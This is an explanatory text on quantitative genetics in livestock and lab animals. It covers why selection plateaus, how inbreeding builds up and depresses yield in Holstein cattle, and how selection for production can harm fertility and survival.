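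| Cause of the stop | Selection stops | Selection reverses |
|---|---|---|
| No genetic variance left | The average stays where it is | No response |
| Natural selection opposes the breeder | The average falls back | The average falls quickly |
| Physical limit | Little change at first | The average moves away from the limit |

If natural selection is holding the flock at 3,000 grams, the average weight falls after the farmer stops choosing heavy birds, because those birds still leave fewer chicks and nothing now offsets that disadvantage. If the flock has instead run out of genetic variance, the average stays the same. The comparison needs an unselected control flock in the same conditions, because a change of feed can also move the average.

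Yoo's fruit fly experiment is an example of natural selection opposing artificial selection. Yoo selected for more abdominal bristles for 80 generations, and the flies kept responding, but much of the gain disappeared when selection stopped. Hill attributes the drop to gene versions that added bristles but reduced fitness. Artificial selection had made them common but had not brought them to fixation, so natural selection could make them rarer again.

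The test can miss permanent harm. Once all the flies carry only the harmful version of a gene, natural selection has no alternative to favour, so the average stays where it is even though fitness has fallen.

If chance has removed useful gene versions, crossing separate lines can help, because each line will probably have lost different ones. In an experiment on nest-building, mice selected to build large nests and others selected to build small ones both reached limits at around generation 20. At generation 46, the researchers crossed replicate lines selected in the same direction. All four resulting hybrid lines passed the old limits after about eight to ten generations of renewed selection. The old lines still had some heritability at their limits, so chance had removed useful versions without exhausting the variance.

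### Mice that would run no farther

Researchers have studied one plateau, in mice, in unusual detail. In 1993 they bought 224 mice from a genetically varied stock, bred them at random for two generations, and divided the descendants into eight closed lines. They bred four lines for wheel running and kept four as controls. In each generation, every young mouse in the selected lines had a wheel for six days. From each of ten families per line, they chose as parents the male and the female that ran farthest on the last two days. Taking parents from every family kept the effective population size at about 35, according to *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* (Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland, 2024).

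The selected lines stopped improving between generations 17 and 25, when they were running about two and a half to three times as far as the controls. The researchers who bred the Longshanks mice suspected that natural selection had stopped progress in lines like these. Hiramatsu and colleagues report that earlier analyses found no sign of this, and that the mice still had genetic variance for running distance when they stopped improving.

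Gene frequencies kept changing after the selected mice's running stopped improving. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* (Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues, 2024) compared the DNA of the selected and control lines. Using the same method for both generations, it found 258 regions that differed at generation 22 but only 11 at generation 61, with almost no overlap among the regions that differed most. In simulations, chance and sampling error were not enough to explain the change. The selected mice also kept a great deal of genetic diversity, even after more than 30 generations without improvement in their running.

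A trade-off between speed and time may explain the limit. A mouse's distance is its average speed multiplied by the time it spends running. In the original mice, the estimated genetic correlation between speed and time (the correlation between their inherited parts) was 0.49, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. After 68 generations of selection, the correlation was −0.86 in one of the selected lines, meaning that mice with genes for running faster tended to have genes for running for less time.

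A correlation like that can cancel most of the genetic variance in distance. On a logarithmic scale, distance is the sum of speed and time. If each has genetic variance V and they are uncorrelated, distance has variance 2V. With a correlation of −0.86, this falls to 2V × (1 − 0.86), or 0.28V. The breeder has about a seventh as much variance in distance to select on, although the variance in speed and time is unchanged.

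Hiramatsu and colleagues tried to get past the limit by crossing two of the selected lines. The first hybrids ran farther than the average of the parent lines, but the advantage faded over nine more generations of selection. In the hybrid line, the estimated heritability was 0.15 for time spent running and 0.06 for distance, the latter indistinguishable from zero. The genetic correlation was still negative, at −0.58. The researchers urge caution because they had only one hybrid line.

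By then, the parent lines had also lost most of the heritability of running distance. They still had genetic variance for distance when they first stopped improving, so its later loss cannot have caused the plateau, though it may now help maintain it.

### Other lines and other limits

Fitness has declined in some lines that reached a plateau. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite two experiments on body mass in mice in which fertility and the survival of young declined in lines at or near their limits. Selection can also produce animals that struggle to stay alive even while the line still has genetic variation. Paul Siegel selected one line of chickens for high weight at eight weeks and another for low weight. After 37 generations, birds in the high line weighed eight times as much as those in the low line, and some of the low-line birds had become anorexic.

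Progress has not stopped in many lines. Japanese quail kept growing heavier over 97 generations of selection. The Dummerstorf mice, with an effective population size of about 60, were still getting heavier after 100 generations, although Hill saw signs that progress was slowing. When selection stopped in part of that line, the mice lost some of the gain, so natural selection was probably opposing the breeders' selection. Flour beetles responded to selection for 130 generations with only a small fall in genetic variance, according to *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*.

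These experiments are typical. Douhard and colleagues (2021), in *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection*, find that most experiments that selected on growth, egg production or litter size in vertebrates for more than 30 generations did not reach a limit.

The lack of progress in racehorses is harder to explain. Winning times in the Kentucky Derby have changed little since about 1950, even though breeders pay heavily for successful sires and studies have put the heritability of racing performance at almost 50%. The best stallions' offspring may get the best trainers, which would inflate that estimate. Hill considers a lack of genetic variation, a physical limit on speed and a shortage of helpful mutations as possible explanations, but admits not knowing the answer.

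### Have gains slowed on farms?

Broiler chickens provide the clearest evidence, because researchers have kept an unselected flock since 1957 for comparison. Hill reports a trial in which researchers raised males from this flock alongside a 2001 commercial breed. On a modern diet, the commercial birds averaged 2,903 grams at six weeks and the unselected birds 641 grams. On a 1957 diet, the averages were 2,271 and 591 grams. Breeding had made the birds about four times as heavy at the same age on the same diet, and Hill attributes roughly 80% of the total improvement in growth to genetics.

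The gains had not slowed by 2001, judging by an earlier trial that used a 1991 commercial breed. On the modern diet of each trial, the 1991 birds were 2.32 kilograms heavier than the control birds, and the 2001 birds were 3.14 kilograms heavier. The gain therefore averaged 68 grams a year from 1957 to 1991 and 82 grams a year over the following decade.

Other farm animals improved too. Geneticists were already debating limits in egg-laying hens in the 1950s, but hens from a 1993 commercial line laid on 73% of days, compared with 57% for a control line dating from 1950. Milk yield in American Holstein cows doubled over almost 50 years, from about 6,000 to 12,000 kilograms a year, and genetics accounted for about half of the increase. Progress accelerated until the 1990s. Hill thinks it then probably slowed somewhat as breeders gave more weight to fertility and health, so slower gains in milk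 yield need not mean that genetic variance is running out.

Hill also looked for lost variance in the animals themselves. The usual estimate of heritability for milk yield rose from about 25% in the 1950s to 35% or more. Recent estimates for growth in two broiler lines were 25% and 32%, no lower than the traditional figure. These figures are only weak evidence that variance has persisted, because better records and more uniform conditions also raise heritability. DNA comparisons do show some loss. Two broilers differ at 4.28 of every thousand DNA letters, compared with 5.28 for a broiler and its wild relative, the red jungle fowl, and only 3.72 for two egg-laying hens.

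From this evidence, Hill concludes that variation "will not run out" as long as breeders keep populations large enough for mutation to replace what is lost. Hill acknowledges a lack of direct evidence that mutation sustains the gains on farms.

Commercial maize now provides a counterexample. Hill reported in 2010 that each year's new varieties had raised American maize yields by about 1% for some 70 years. Breeders produce these varieties by crossing inbred lines from two groups, stiff-stalk and non-stiff-stalk. In *Dissecting genetic variance structure and evaluating genomic prediction models for single-cross hybrids*, Godoy, Edwards and colleagues measured how much the lines in each group differed in the average performance of their hybrids. They detected no such variance for grain yield among stiff-stalk lines that flower at an intermediate date. Hybrids of intermediate maturity dominate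 commercial production in the United States, according to the University of Illinois' *Illinois study reveals major genetic weakness for future corn breeding* (2026).

The study tested 162 hybrids at more than 30 sites, but the hybrids came from only 13 stiff-stalk lines spread across early, intermediate and late types. With so few lines in each type, the study could have missed a modest amount of variance. It also found ample variance for yield in the other groups, so breeders can bring variation in from those.

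### How often does variance run out?

Running out of genetic variance seems to explain only a minority of the stops. Few of these cases fit that explanation, though they are not a random sample and can't give a percentage. The low maize strains reached physical limits, the running mice stopped improving while they still had genetic variance, and falling fertility probably helped stop progress in some of the mice selected for size. The stiff-stalk maize is the best candidate for true exhaustion, while the nest-building mice had lost useful gene versions but not all their variance. Hillis and colleagues also note that selection experiments have often found genetic variation remaining at a selection limit.

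Selection and chance remove genetic variation from small closed populations, as the theory predicts. But when a line stops improving, the breeder should check for a physical limit, falling fitness or a trade-off between the trait's components before concluding that its genetic variation is gone.

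## What does inbreeding do to selected populations?

Falling fitness can stop a line's progress even when the line still has genetic variance. Mating between relatives is a common cause of this decline, and it is usually an unintended result of choosing few parents.

### Why selected animals are related

A calf's pedigree has 1,024 places for ancestors ten generations back. If only 100 animals were breeding then, the same animals must fill many of those places, on both the mother's and father's sides. So the calf's parents are related, however carefully the farmer pairs them.

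Strong selection shrinks the pool of ancestors, especially when the best animals come from a few good families. Artificial insemination shrinks it further, because one bull can sire thousands of calves without leaving his stall. If N_m males and N_f females breed, and their numbers of offspring differ only by chance, the effective population size is

Ne = 4 × N_m × N_f / (N_m + N_f)

A population of a million cows and 25 bulls has an effective population size (Ne) of about 100. Holsteins, the dominant dairy breed, number in the millions, but their Ne is also around 100. *Genome-Wide Estimates of Coancestry, Inbreeding and Effective Population Size* attributes this to the extreme use of a few elite sires.

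According to the trade magazine The Bullvine, 99.84% of the Holstein bulls that supply semen in North America trace back through their fathers to two bulls, Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief and Round Oak Rag Apple Elevation. This figure overstates the two bulls' genetic influence, because only the Y chromosome follows the male line. Across the whole genome, Chief accounts for about 14% of the breed and Elevation for about 15%, which are still large shares for two animals born in the 1960s. Buying semen abroad adds little new variation, because breeders in many countries use the same families.

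### The inbreeding coefficient

The inbreeding coefficient, F, is the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene descend from a single copy in a common ancestor. If one bull sired both of a calf's parents with two unrelated cows, the chance that both parents inherited the same copy from him is 1/2. Each parent then has a 1/2 chance of passing that copy to the calf, so F is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 12.5%.

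In a closed population, average F grows at the same rate at which chance removes genetic variance. Each generation covers 1/(2Ne) of the remaining distance to complete inbreeding, so after t generations

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

With an Ne of 50, F reaches 39% after fifty generations.

The inbreeding coefficient, F, is always measured relative to a starting point. Pedigree estimates treat the earliest recorded ancestors as unrelated, which they rarely were. Geneticists can instead measure how much of an animal's DNA lies in long stretches where the copies from its two parents are identical. Ablondi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic Diversity in the Italian Holstein Dairy Cattle*, applied both methods to 74,485 cows and found average inbreeding of 7% from pedigrees and 17% from DNA.

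### From hidden genes to lower yields

A mutation that disables a gene often does no harm to an animal that still has one working copy. If such a recessive mutation has a frequency of 1%, random mating gives two copies to only one calf in 10,000, while 198 are healthy carriers with one copy. Selection barely reduces the mutation's frequency, because nearly all the copies are in carriers.

Mating between relatives changes this. For a version with frequency q, the share of calves with two copies is

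q² + Fq(1 − q)

Among calves whose parents are half-siblings, the figure is about 13 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. A breed carries many such versions, each rare, so an inbred calf is much more likely to have two copies of at least one.

Traits such as milk yield suffer in a less dramatic way. Suppose that cows with one good and one poor copy of a gene yield more than the midpoint between cows with two good copies and cows with two poor ones, and call the difference d. These mixed cows make up 2pq of a randomly mating herd, where p and q are the frequencies of the two versions. Inbreeding reduces their share to 2pq(1 − F), so average yield falls by 2pqdF. Doekes, Bijma and Windig (2021), in *How Depressing Is Inbreeding?*, give the total over all genes, which produces a linear rule:

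average at F = average without inbreeding − bF, where b = Σ 2pqd

If good versions of genes were no more dominant than poor ones, the dominance effects (the values of d) would cancel and inbreeding would not lower the average. The rule also assumes that genes do not affect one another's action. *Inbreeding Depression and Purging for Meat Performance Traits in German Sheep Breeds* reports that in livestock, a straight line fits the decline well up to about 10–20% inbreeding.

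Doekes, Veerkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding depression due to recent and ancient inbreeding*, estimated b from the records of 38,792 Dutch cows. Each extra percentage point of inbreeding, measured from DNA, went with 36.3 kg less milk over a 305-day lactation, so b is 3,630 kg. A cow with an F of 15% should therefore give 363 kg less than one with an F of 5%, a difference of 4.5% of the average yield of 8,091 kg. Her calvings should also be about five days further apart.

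Most estimates for livestock are smaller. In a 2021 review of 154 studies covering seven species, Doekes and colleagues found a median loss of 0.13% of a trait's average for each percentage point of pedigree inbreeding. Even this estimate may be too high, because small studies that found a benefit from inbreeding seem to have gone unpublished. They also found no sign that inbreeding harms reproduction and survival more than it harms production.

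### Holsteins before and after genomic selection

Around 2009, dairy breeders began choosing parents with a statistical model that predicts breeding merit from DNA markers, a method called genomic selection. They no longer had to wait for a bull's daughters to produce milk before using him widely.

The table shows the yearly rise in average pedigree inbreeding, in percentage points. The Canadian figures come from Van Doormaal's *Inbreeding Update* (2022), the Italian ones from Ablondi and colleagues, and the American ones from VanRaden's *Genomic Tools to Improve Progress and Preserve Variation for Future Generations*.

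| Holsteins in | Earlier period | Just before genomic selection | After its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.28 (1990–2000) | 0.09 (2000–2010) | 0.26 (2010–2020) |
| United States | 0.16 (1985–2000) | 0.11 (2000–2009) | 0.17 (2009–2015) |
| Italy | no figure | 0.14 (2006–2010) | 0.47 (2015–2019) |

Inbreeding sped up in all three countries. But in Canada and the United States it only returned to roughly its earlier pace, so a comparison with the years just before genomic selection exaggerates the change. Inbreeding also slowed in the Dutch and Flemish population around 2000, when breeders began to limit the relatedness of the parents they chose and changed their breeding goals. According to *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks*, the rate of inbreeding there then rose to between 1.8% and 2.8% per generation after 2010.

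Inbreeding has risen partly because generations have become shorter. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the average age of North American sires when their offspring were born fell from six years to three. In the Italian DNA data, the yearly increase in inbreeding more than doubled, from 0.32 to 0.70 points, but the increase per generation grew only from 1.72 to 2.1 points. Most of the yearly acceleration therefore came from fitting more generations into the same number of years.

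In *Effect of genomic selection on rate of inbreeding and coancestry*, Makanjuola, Miglior and colleagues (2020) estimated that inbreeding in North American Holsteins increased by 0.75–1.16% per generation between 1990 and 2018, which corresponds to an effective population size (Ne) of 43 to 66. In the decade of genomic selection, the rate was 1.19–2.06%, and the same conversion gives an Ne of 24 to 42. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization regards an Ne below 50, or more than 1% of new inbreeding per generation, as a threat to a breed's long-term fitness.

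Ablondi and colleagues estimated that Ne in Italy had risen in recent generations, to 55 by pedigree and 120 by DNA, even as inbreeding accelerated. They found this counterintuitive and offered as one possible explanation that DNA markers distinguish between full siblings, so breeders less often select several from one family. The DNA estimate is also based on associations between markers rather than on the increase in F, so it need not agree with the other figures.

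Inbreeding in Holsteins keeps rising. Canadian Holstein heifers born in 2021 had an average F of 8.86% by pedigree, and The Bullvine reports 9.99% for those born in 2024. The inbreeding expected in the offspring of American Holsteins, based on how closely the cows are related to the rest of the breed, rose from 7.5% for cows born in 2015 to 9.4% for those born in 2020 (Cole, 2025, *What Role Does Inbreeding Play in Genetic Base Changes?*).

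So far, inbreeding has slowed progress in milk yield without reversing it. If inbreeding measured from DNA rises by 0.70 points a year, as in Italy, and each point reduces yield as much as in the Dutch herds, the loss is about 25 kg of milk per cow per year. American Holsteins gained about 60 kg a year from genetics over the half-century that Hill reviewed. Cole told the farming magazine Hoard's Dairyman that nobody knows how much inbreeding is too much, or whether the damage will be gradual or sudden.

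### One bull's hidden gene

Chief, born in 1962, had more than 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and two million recorded great-granddaughters. He also had one faulty copy of the APAF1 gene, in which a single changed DNA letter makes cells stop building the gene's protein less than halfway through. Cells need this protein for programmed cell death, which shapes the developing embryo, and most mice with no working copy of the gene die before birth.

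The fault did no visible harm while calves could inherit it from only one parent. Once Chief's descendants were common enough to mate with one another, some embryos inherited it from both parents. These embryos died, mostly between 60 and 200 days into pregnancy, and farmers saw only that the cows had failed to stay pregnant.

Geneticists first noticed that no living Holstein carried two copies of a particular stretch of Chief's DNA, although some should have. They then sequenced Chief and three of his sons and found the mutation within that stretch. Later tests on 246,773 Holsteins found 5,299 with one faulty copy and none with two, though random mating should produce about 28 with two at that frequency.

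They estimated that the fault had caused 525,000 abortions worldwide over 35 years. They assumed that 4.5% of parents are carriers and that each carrier passes on the fault half the time. Both parents therefore pass it on in about one pregnancy in 2,000 (0.0225 × 0.0225), and those pregnancies end in abortion. For 30 million cows, that is about 15,000 abortions a year. At $800 each, the 525,000 abortions cost about $420 million.

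The estimate is rough. More than 8% of American Holsteins were carriers in the 1980s and 1990s, so losses then would have been about three times as high. But farmers avoid some matings between relatives, which reduces the losses. In one group of 58,453 animals, the expected number of calves with two faulty copies was 23 from the actual pairings, compared with 30 under random mating.

Even so, the same geneticists valued the extra milk from Chief's genes at $30 billion, about 70 times the cost of the abortions. The faulty gene spread because breeders used one carrier so heavily, not because high yields depended on it. Chief's son S-W-D Valiant did not inherit the gene and still became one of the breed's most influential sires, with more than 36,000 daughters.

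### Purging

Inbreeding also exposes harmful recessive versions of genes to selection. An animal with two copies of such a version dies or leaves fewer offspring, which removes both copies at once in a process geneticists call purging.

Inbreeding can speed up the loss of a lethal fault like the one in APAF1. Under random mating, the deaths of affected embryos would take about 75 generations to reduce carriers from 8% of the population to 2%. If matings between relatives kept F at 5%, this would take about 20 generations, though more embryos would die at first. Carriers had actually fallen to 2% of American Holsteins by 2015, in far fewer than 20 generations, because breeders selected for fertility and against the fault itself.

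Researchers look for purging across all genes by dividing inbreeding into two parts. In ancestral inbreeding, an animal inherits the same gene copy from both parents, and so did one of its ancestors. That ancestor lived to reproduce, so the copy is less likely to be very harmful. In new inbreeding, the animal is the first in its ancestry to inherit that copy from both parents.

In the Dutch cows, each point of new inbreeding was associated with a loss of 2.42 kg of milk fat per lactation. Ancestral inbreeding had no detectable effect, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true loss could have been more than half as large. The contrast was similar in Irish cows, which produced 32.4 kg less milk for each point of new inbreeding and 8.8 kg less for each point of ancestral inbreeding, according to *Effect of recent and ancient inbreeding on production and fertility traits*. Using another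 measure of ancestral inbreeding, Mc Parland, Kearney and Berry (2009) found in *Purging of inbreeding depression within the Irish Holstein-Friesian population* that yield rose slightly as ancestral inbreeding increased.

DNA provides a second test of purging. Reproduction gradually breaks up the identical stretches that an animal inherits from a common ancestor, so long stretches indicate more recent inbreeding than short ones. If purging works, short stretches should do less harm. Doekes and colleagues found no clear difference in the Dutch cows. But in *Inbreeding depression affecting stayability in Italian Holstein cows*, Panetto, Maltecca and colleagues (2026) found that only the longer stretches reduced a cow's chance of remaining in the herd from one calving to the next.

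Purging seems to make old inbreeding less harmful, at least for some traits. It works best against lethal gene versions and when inbreeding builds up slowly. A mildly harmful version can become fixed by chance before selection removes it.

### Few parents or a poor target?

Inbreeding depression can occur without any selection, let alone selection for a poor target. Charles Darwin compared the offspring of self-fertilised plants with the offspring of crosses between unrelated plants in 57 species. The self-fertilised offspring were shorter and lighter and produced fewer seeds, although he was not breeding them for yield.

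Both problems can occur together in herds. Sánchez-Molano, Pong-Wong and Banos (2016), in *Genomic-Based Optimum Contribution in Conservation and Genetic Improvement Programs*, separated them in a simulation of 1,000 animals per generation. They gave production and fitness a genetic correlation of −0.5, so genes that raised one tended to lower the other, and assumed that each 10-percentage-point increase in inbreeding reduced fitness by 5%. The table gives the average change per generation between generations 6 and 20, in the simulation's units.

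| Breeding scheme | Inherited merit for fitness | Actual fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10%, chosen for production alone | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| Best 10%, with production and fitness weighted equally | +0.10 | −0.34 |
| No artificial selection | 0 | −0.02 |

When breeders gave fitness and production equal weight, the animals inherited better genes for fitness in each generation but still became less fit, because inbreeding rose by almost 0.9 points per generation. When breeders selected for production alone, the poor target caused about a third of the decline in fitness and inbreeding caused the rest. Those shares depend on the assumed strength of inbreeding depression, so they do not apply to real herds.

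A breeder can often tell inbreeding depression apart from the side effects of selection by crossing unrelated lines that were selected for the same trait. The offspring have an inbreeding coefficient (F) close to zero, so most of the inbreeding depression disappears in one generation. If both lines carry genes that raise yield at the expense of fertility, the offspring inherit those genes from both parents and their fertility stays low.

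## Why does selection for production come to harm fertility and survival?

When breeders select for yield, they spread genes that raise yield but lower fertility. This conflict between yield and fertility may exist before selection starts, or it may develop later in a population whose most productive animals were once its most fertile.

### How selection on one trait changes another

When the chicken farmer breeds from the heaviest birds, every trait that shares genes with weight changes too. Geneticists call this the correlated response. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula:

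CR₂ = i h₁ h₂ r_g σ₂

The farmer selects on trait 1, and trait 2 changes with it. h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of their heritabilities, r_g is the genetic correlation between them, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2.

Suppose the farmer's hens hatch an average of 100 chicks each, with a standard deviation of 20. This number has a heritability of 0.1 and a genetic correlation of −0.3 with weight. If weight has a heritability of 0.4 and the farmer keeps the heaviest fifth, the correlated response is 1.4 × 0.63 × 0.32 × (−0.3) × 20, or about −1.7 chicks. After one generation, birds are 112 grams heavier on average, and each hen hatches about 1.7 fewer chicks.

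The formula follows from the same reasoning as the breeder's equation. The slope that relates a bird's genetic merit for hatching to its weight is the genetic covariance of the two traits divided by the variance in weight. Multiplying this slope by the selection differential gives i × covariance / σ₁, which is the same formula in different symbols.

The farmer may not see the conflict by looking at the flock. The correlation between the traits as measured is

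r_p = h₁ h₂ r_g + e₁ e₂ r_e

where r_e is the correlation between the environmental parts of the traits and each e is √(1 − h²). Good feeding might make hens both heavier and more fertile, so suppose r_e is 0.2. The measured correlation is then −0.06 + 0.15, or about +0.09. Heavier hens hatch slightly more chicks than lighter ones, yet breeding from them lowers the number hatched.

### What happened to poultry, pigs and cows

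Rauw and colleagues collected more than 100 references on the side effects of selection. The most striking cases come from poultry, which breeders had selected almost entirely for body weight at a given age. In one trial, 9.7% of commercial broilers from 1991 died within six weeks, compared with 2.2% of birds from an unselected 1957 strain. A cartilage defect at the top of the shin bone affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the others. The two strains came from different populations, so part of these differences may not be due to selection.

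Turkeys bred to be heavy at 16 weeks old were more likely than unselected turkeys to die of infections. In a natural outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease, 11.8% of the selected birds died, compared with 1.6% of the unselected birds. After exposure to Newcastle disease virus, 32.5% of the selected birds and 15.8% of the unselected birds died. Heavy males also injured hens during mating, so breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination.

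Counting eggs alone would have missed some of the damage to reproduction. Broiler hens from a line selected for high weight laid more eggs than hens from a line selected for low weight, but 17.1% of their eggs were defective, compared with 2.4% in the low-weight line. In another line, selected for weight at 12 weeks, the share of fertile eggs that hatched fell by 1.11% per generation over 15 generations.

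In a line of pigs selected for lean growth, 41.5% of boars had weak rear legs, compared with 28.1% of unselected boars. The evidence for dairy cows is more mixed. Rauw and colleagues list four selection experiments lasting 16 to 20 years, and only two found that cows bred for high yield took longer to conceive after calving. One found a large difference, 217 days against 74, but had only 20 cows. The other had about a thousand records of Jersey cows and found a smaller difference, 110 days against 99.

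Rauw and colleagues attribute the difference between species to how the animals were selected. Selection in cattle and pigs had been less intense, covered more traits and run for fewer generations. They set out to collect undesirable effects, so their review can't show how often selection for production leaves fitness unharmed. They expect such selection to have desirable side effects too.

The harm also depends on which measure breeders select for. In a Dutch experiment, two lines of broilers were meant to produce meat more efficiently, one selected for weight and the other for needing less feed per gram of growth. In the weight line, 7.4% of the birds died, compared with 2.0% in the feed line. Severe cartilage defects affected 28% of the males in the weight line and 3% in the feed line.

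### Genes with opposite effects on two traits

The simplest explanation is that the genetic correlation between production and fertility or survival was negative from the start. A single gene may affect both traits (pleiotropy), or a gene for one may lie close to a gene for the other on the same chromosome. Reproduction gradually separates neighbouring genes, but it can't separate two effects of the same gene.

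The myostatin gene in cattle is an example of pleiotropy. A working copy limits muscle growth. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) reports that cattle in which the gene is inactive have much more muscle, but are less fertile, have more difficult births and lose more calves. A breeder who selects for muscle will therefore spread these problems too. Extra muscle does not always bring them, however. A 1997 study found none of them in sheep with a gene variant called callipyge, which are similarly muscular, though their meat is less tender.

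If yield and fitness are negatively correlated from the start, selection for yield lowers fitness from the first generation, at a fairly steady rate. In the chicken flock, ten generations of selection would reduce the number of chicks per hen by about 17 if nothing else changed. This mechanism can't explain the harm in a population where yield and fitness were positively correlated at first.

### Why a helpful correlation weakens

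Suppose instead that the genetic correlation between weight and fertility is +0.5, and that the farmer knows every bird's genetic merit for weight exactly. Choosing the best fifth removes 78% of the variance in that merit (the k of the Bulmer effect). The covariance between the two traits shrinks by the same fraction, from 0.5 to 0.11 if both variances start at 1. Variance in fertility falls much less, to about 0.8, because the farmer selects on it only indirectly. Among the chosen birds, the correlation is therefore

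0.11 / √(0.22 × 0.805) ≈ 0.26

The chosen birds resemble one another in weight, so the small differences that remain say little about fertility.

Reproduction restores much of the correlation, bringing it back to 0.41 among the chicks, because the random draw of gene copies supplies half of the original variances and covariance. If the farmer keeps selecting in the same way, the correlation settles near 0.40. If the farmer instead selects on the birds' own weights, and heritability is 0.4, the correlation among the parents falls only to 0.43.

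This process cannot turn a positive correlation negative, because it only multiplies the covariance by a fraction between zero and one. It weakens negative correlations in the same way. Hidalgo, Tsuruta and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in genetic parameters for fitness and growth traits in pigs*, cite a theoretical study by Villanueva and Kennedy, which found that when breeders select on one trait, its genetic correlation with any other trait moves towards zero, and the variances settle after about four rounds of selection. So if production and fertility start out positively correlated, selecting for production improves fertility less and less, but does not start to reduce it.

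### Selecting for two traits at once

The correlation between two traits can change from positive to negative when breeders select on an index, a weighted sum of several traits. Gene versions that improve both traits raise the index most, so they spread and reach fixation first. The remaining variation comes increasingly from genes that improve one trait at the expense of the other. Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, trace this argument to a 1960 textbook by the geneticist Douglas Falconer.

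Let A be an animal's merit from genes that help growth and fertility equally, and B its merit from genes that help growth and harm fertility equally. Growth is then X = A + B and fertility is Y = A − B. If A and B vary independently, X and Y each have variance Var(A) + Var(B), and their covariance is Var(A) − Var(B). Suppose A starts with a variance of 3 and B with a variance of 1.

| Variance of A | Variance of B | Covariance of X and Y | Genetic correlation |
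|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.33 |

If the breeder gives the two traits equal weight, the index is X + Y = 2A. Selection then acts only on A and reduces its variance, while B's stays the same. The correlation between the traits has fallen from 0.5 to −0.33, even though no gene has changed its effect. A breeder who now selects for growth alone will lower fertility, although the same choice would have raised it at the start.

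The Bulmer effect alone can't produce this reversal. If genes are inherited independently, it can reduce A's variance by at most half, to 1.5, which leaves the correlation at 0.2. A negative correlation requires a lasting loss of variance in A, so it should take many generations to appear when many genes are involved.

A breeder who selects only for growth favours A and B alike, so the balance between them need not change. But natural selection for fertility may be acting on the same animals, and the combined effect resembles selection on an index of growth and fertility.

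Weller and colleagues looked for the predicted changes in Israeli Holsteins. They divided records of about 625,000 cows born between 1988 and 2016 into three periods and estimated the genetic correlation between protein yield and conception at −0.38, −0.37 and −0.38. Heritability rose from 0.41 to 0.45 for protein yield and from 0.04 to 0.05 for conception, so neither trait showed any sign of lost variance.

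These results count against a rapid effect, but they are a weak test of Falconer's argument. The period covered only about six generations, and conception did not enter the Israeli index until 2000. With thousands of genes involved, few useful versions of those genes would have come near fixation in that time.

The Israeli records also show why a fall in fertility is poor evidence of genetic harm. Weller and colleagues score conception as 100 divided by the number of inseminations a cow needs. This score fell from 55.6 for cows born in 1983 to 46.5 for those born in 2018, but over nearly the same period, the cows' average genetic merit for conception rose by 1.8 points. Something other than genes, perhaps herd management, must have caused the decline.

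### When the body's resources run short

Yield and fertility both need energy. In 1963 the geneticist Rendel suggested that two traits will be positively correlated when animals differ mainly in how much energy they obtain, and negatively correlated when energy is limited and the traits compete for it. If the table's A stands for the energy an animal obtains and its B for the extra share that goes to growth, the correlation turns negative once animals differ less in A than in B.

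Goddard and Beilharz later added that the components of fitness multiply, while the resources they use add up. Suppose a sow has 10 units of energy to divide between surviving to have more litters and having larger ones, and each unit adds one litter or one piglet per litter. An even split gives 5 litters of 5, or 25 piglets. If selection for litter size shifts the split to 2 and 8, she has 2 litters of 8, or 16 piglets. Had she started with 8 litters of 2, selection for litter size would at first have raised her total, which peaks at an even split and falls beyond it.

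Some broilers seem to have little room to increase their energy intake. Rauw and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers force-fed day-old chicks from lines selected for high and low weight. They could give the low-weight chicks 150% more than the chicks ate by choice, but could not overfeed the high-weight chicks at all. Over the first three weeks, they could overfeed the low-weight chicks by 23% and the high-weight chicks by 10%. Birds from a high-weight line apparently eat until their gut is full, so any further growth has to come from using food differently.

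After calving, dairy cows run an energy deficit because they put more energy into milk than they can get from food. Cows that gave over 12,000 kg of milk lost 0.64 points of body condition on a five-point scale in early lactation, while those that gave under 6,000 kg lost 0.38. In another study, cows first ovulated about 10 days after the deficit was at its worst, so a longer deficit could delay the next pregnancy.

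*Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity* (Misztal and Gowane, 2025) describes a correlation that changed sign in this way. Thin Holsteins once had longer productive lives, because fat cows turned feed into fat instead of milk. As yields rose, cows needed body fat to get through the months of energy deficit, and the correlation between thinness and productive life became negative.

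Other correlations in dairy cattle have reversed too. Hidalgo and colleagues cite an Australian study in which the genetic correlation between milk yield and survival fell from 0.45 in 1993–94 to −0.15 in 2009–10. In the United States, the correlation between milk yield and productive life fell from 0.26 in 1981 to −0.08 in 1996. Competition for energy could explain both reversals, but so could changes in why farmers cull cows. A cow "survives" in these records until the farmer culls her, and farmers are more likely to cull cows that give little milk. If they began to cull more for infertility and less for low yield, the correlation would fall even if the cows' biology had stayed the same.

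The resource explanation also predicts that better feed and housing will ease the conflict and harsher conditions will worsen it. High-yielding Western cows do struggle to stay healthy and fertile in the tropics. But they face more heat and disease there as well as poorer feed, so it's unclear how much of their difficulty comes from scarce energy.

### When a productive animal harms its neighbours

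Selection can also reduce survival because an animal can raise its own yield by reducing another's. Suppose nine hens share a cage, and a gene for aggression makes a hen lay five more eggs a year but makes each of her eight cagemates lay one fewer. Within any cage, the hens with the gene lay the most. A farmer who picks the best layer from each cage therefore spreads the gene, and once every hen has it, each gains five eggs from her own aggression and loses eight to her cagemates'. Geneticists call the gain a direct effect and the loss a social effect.

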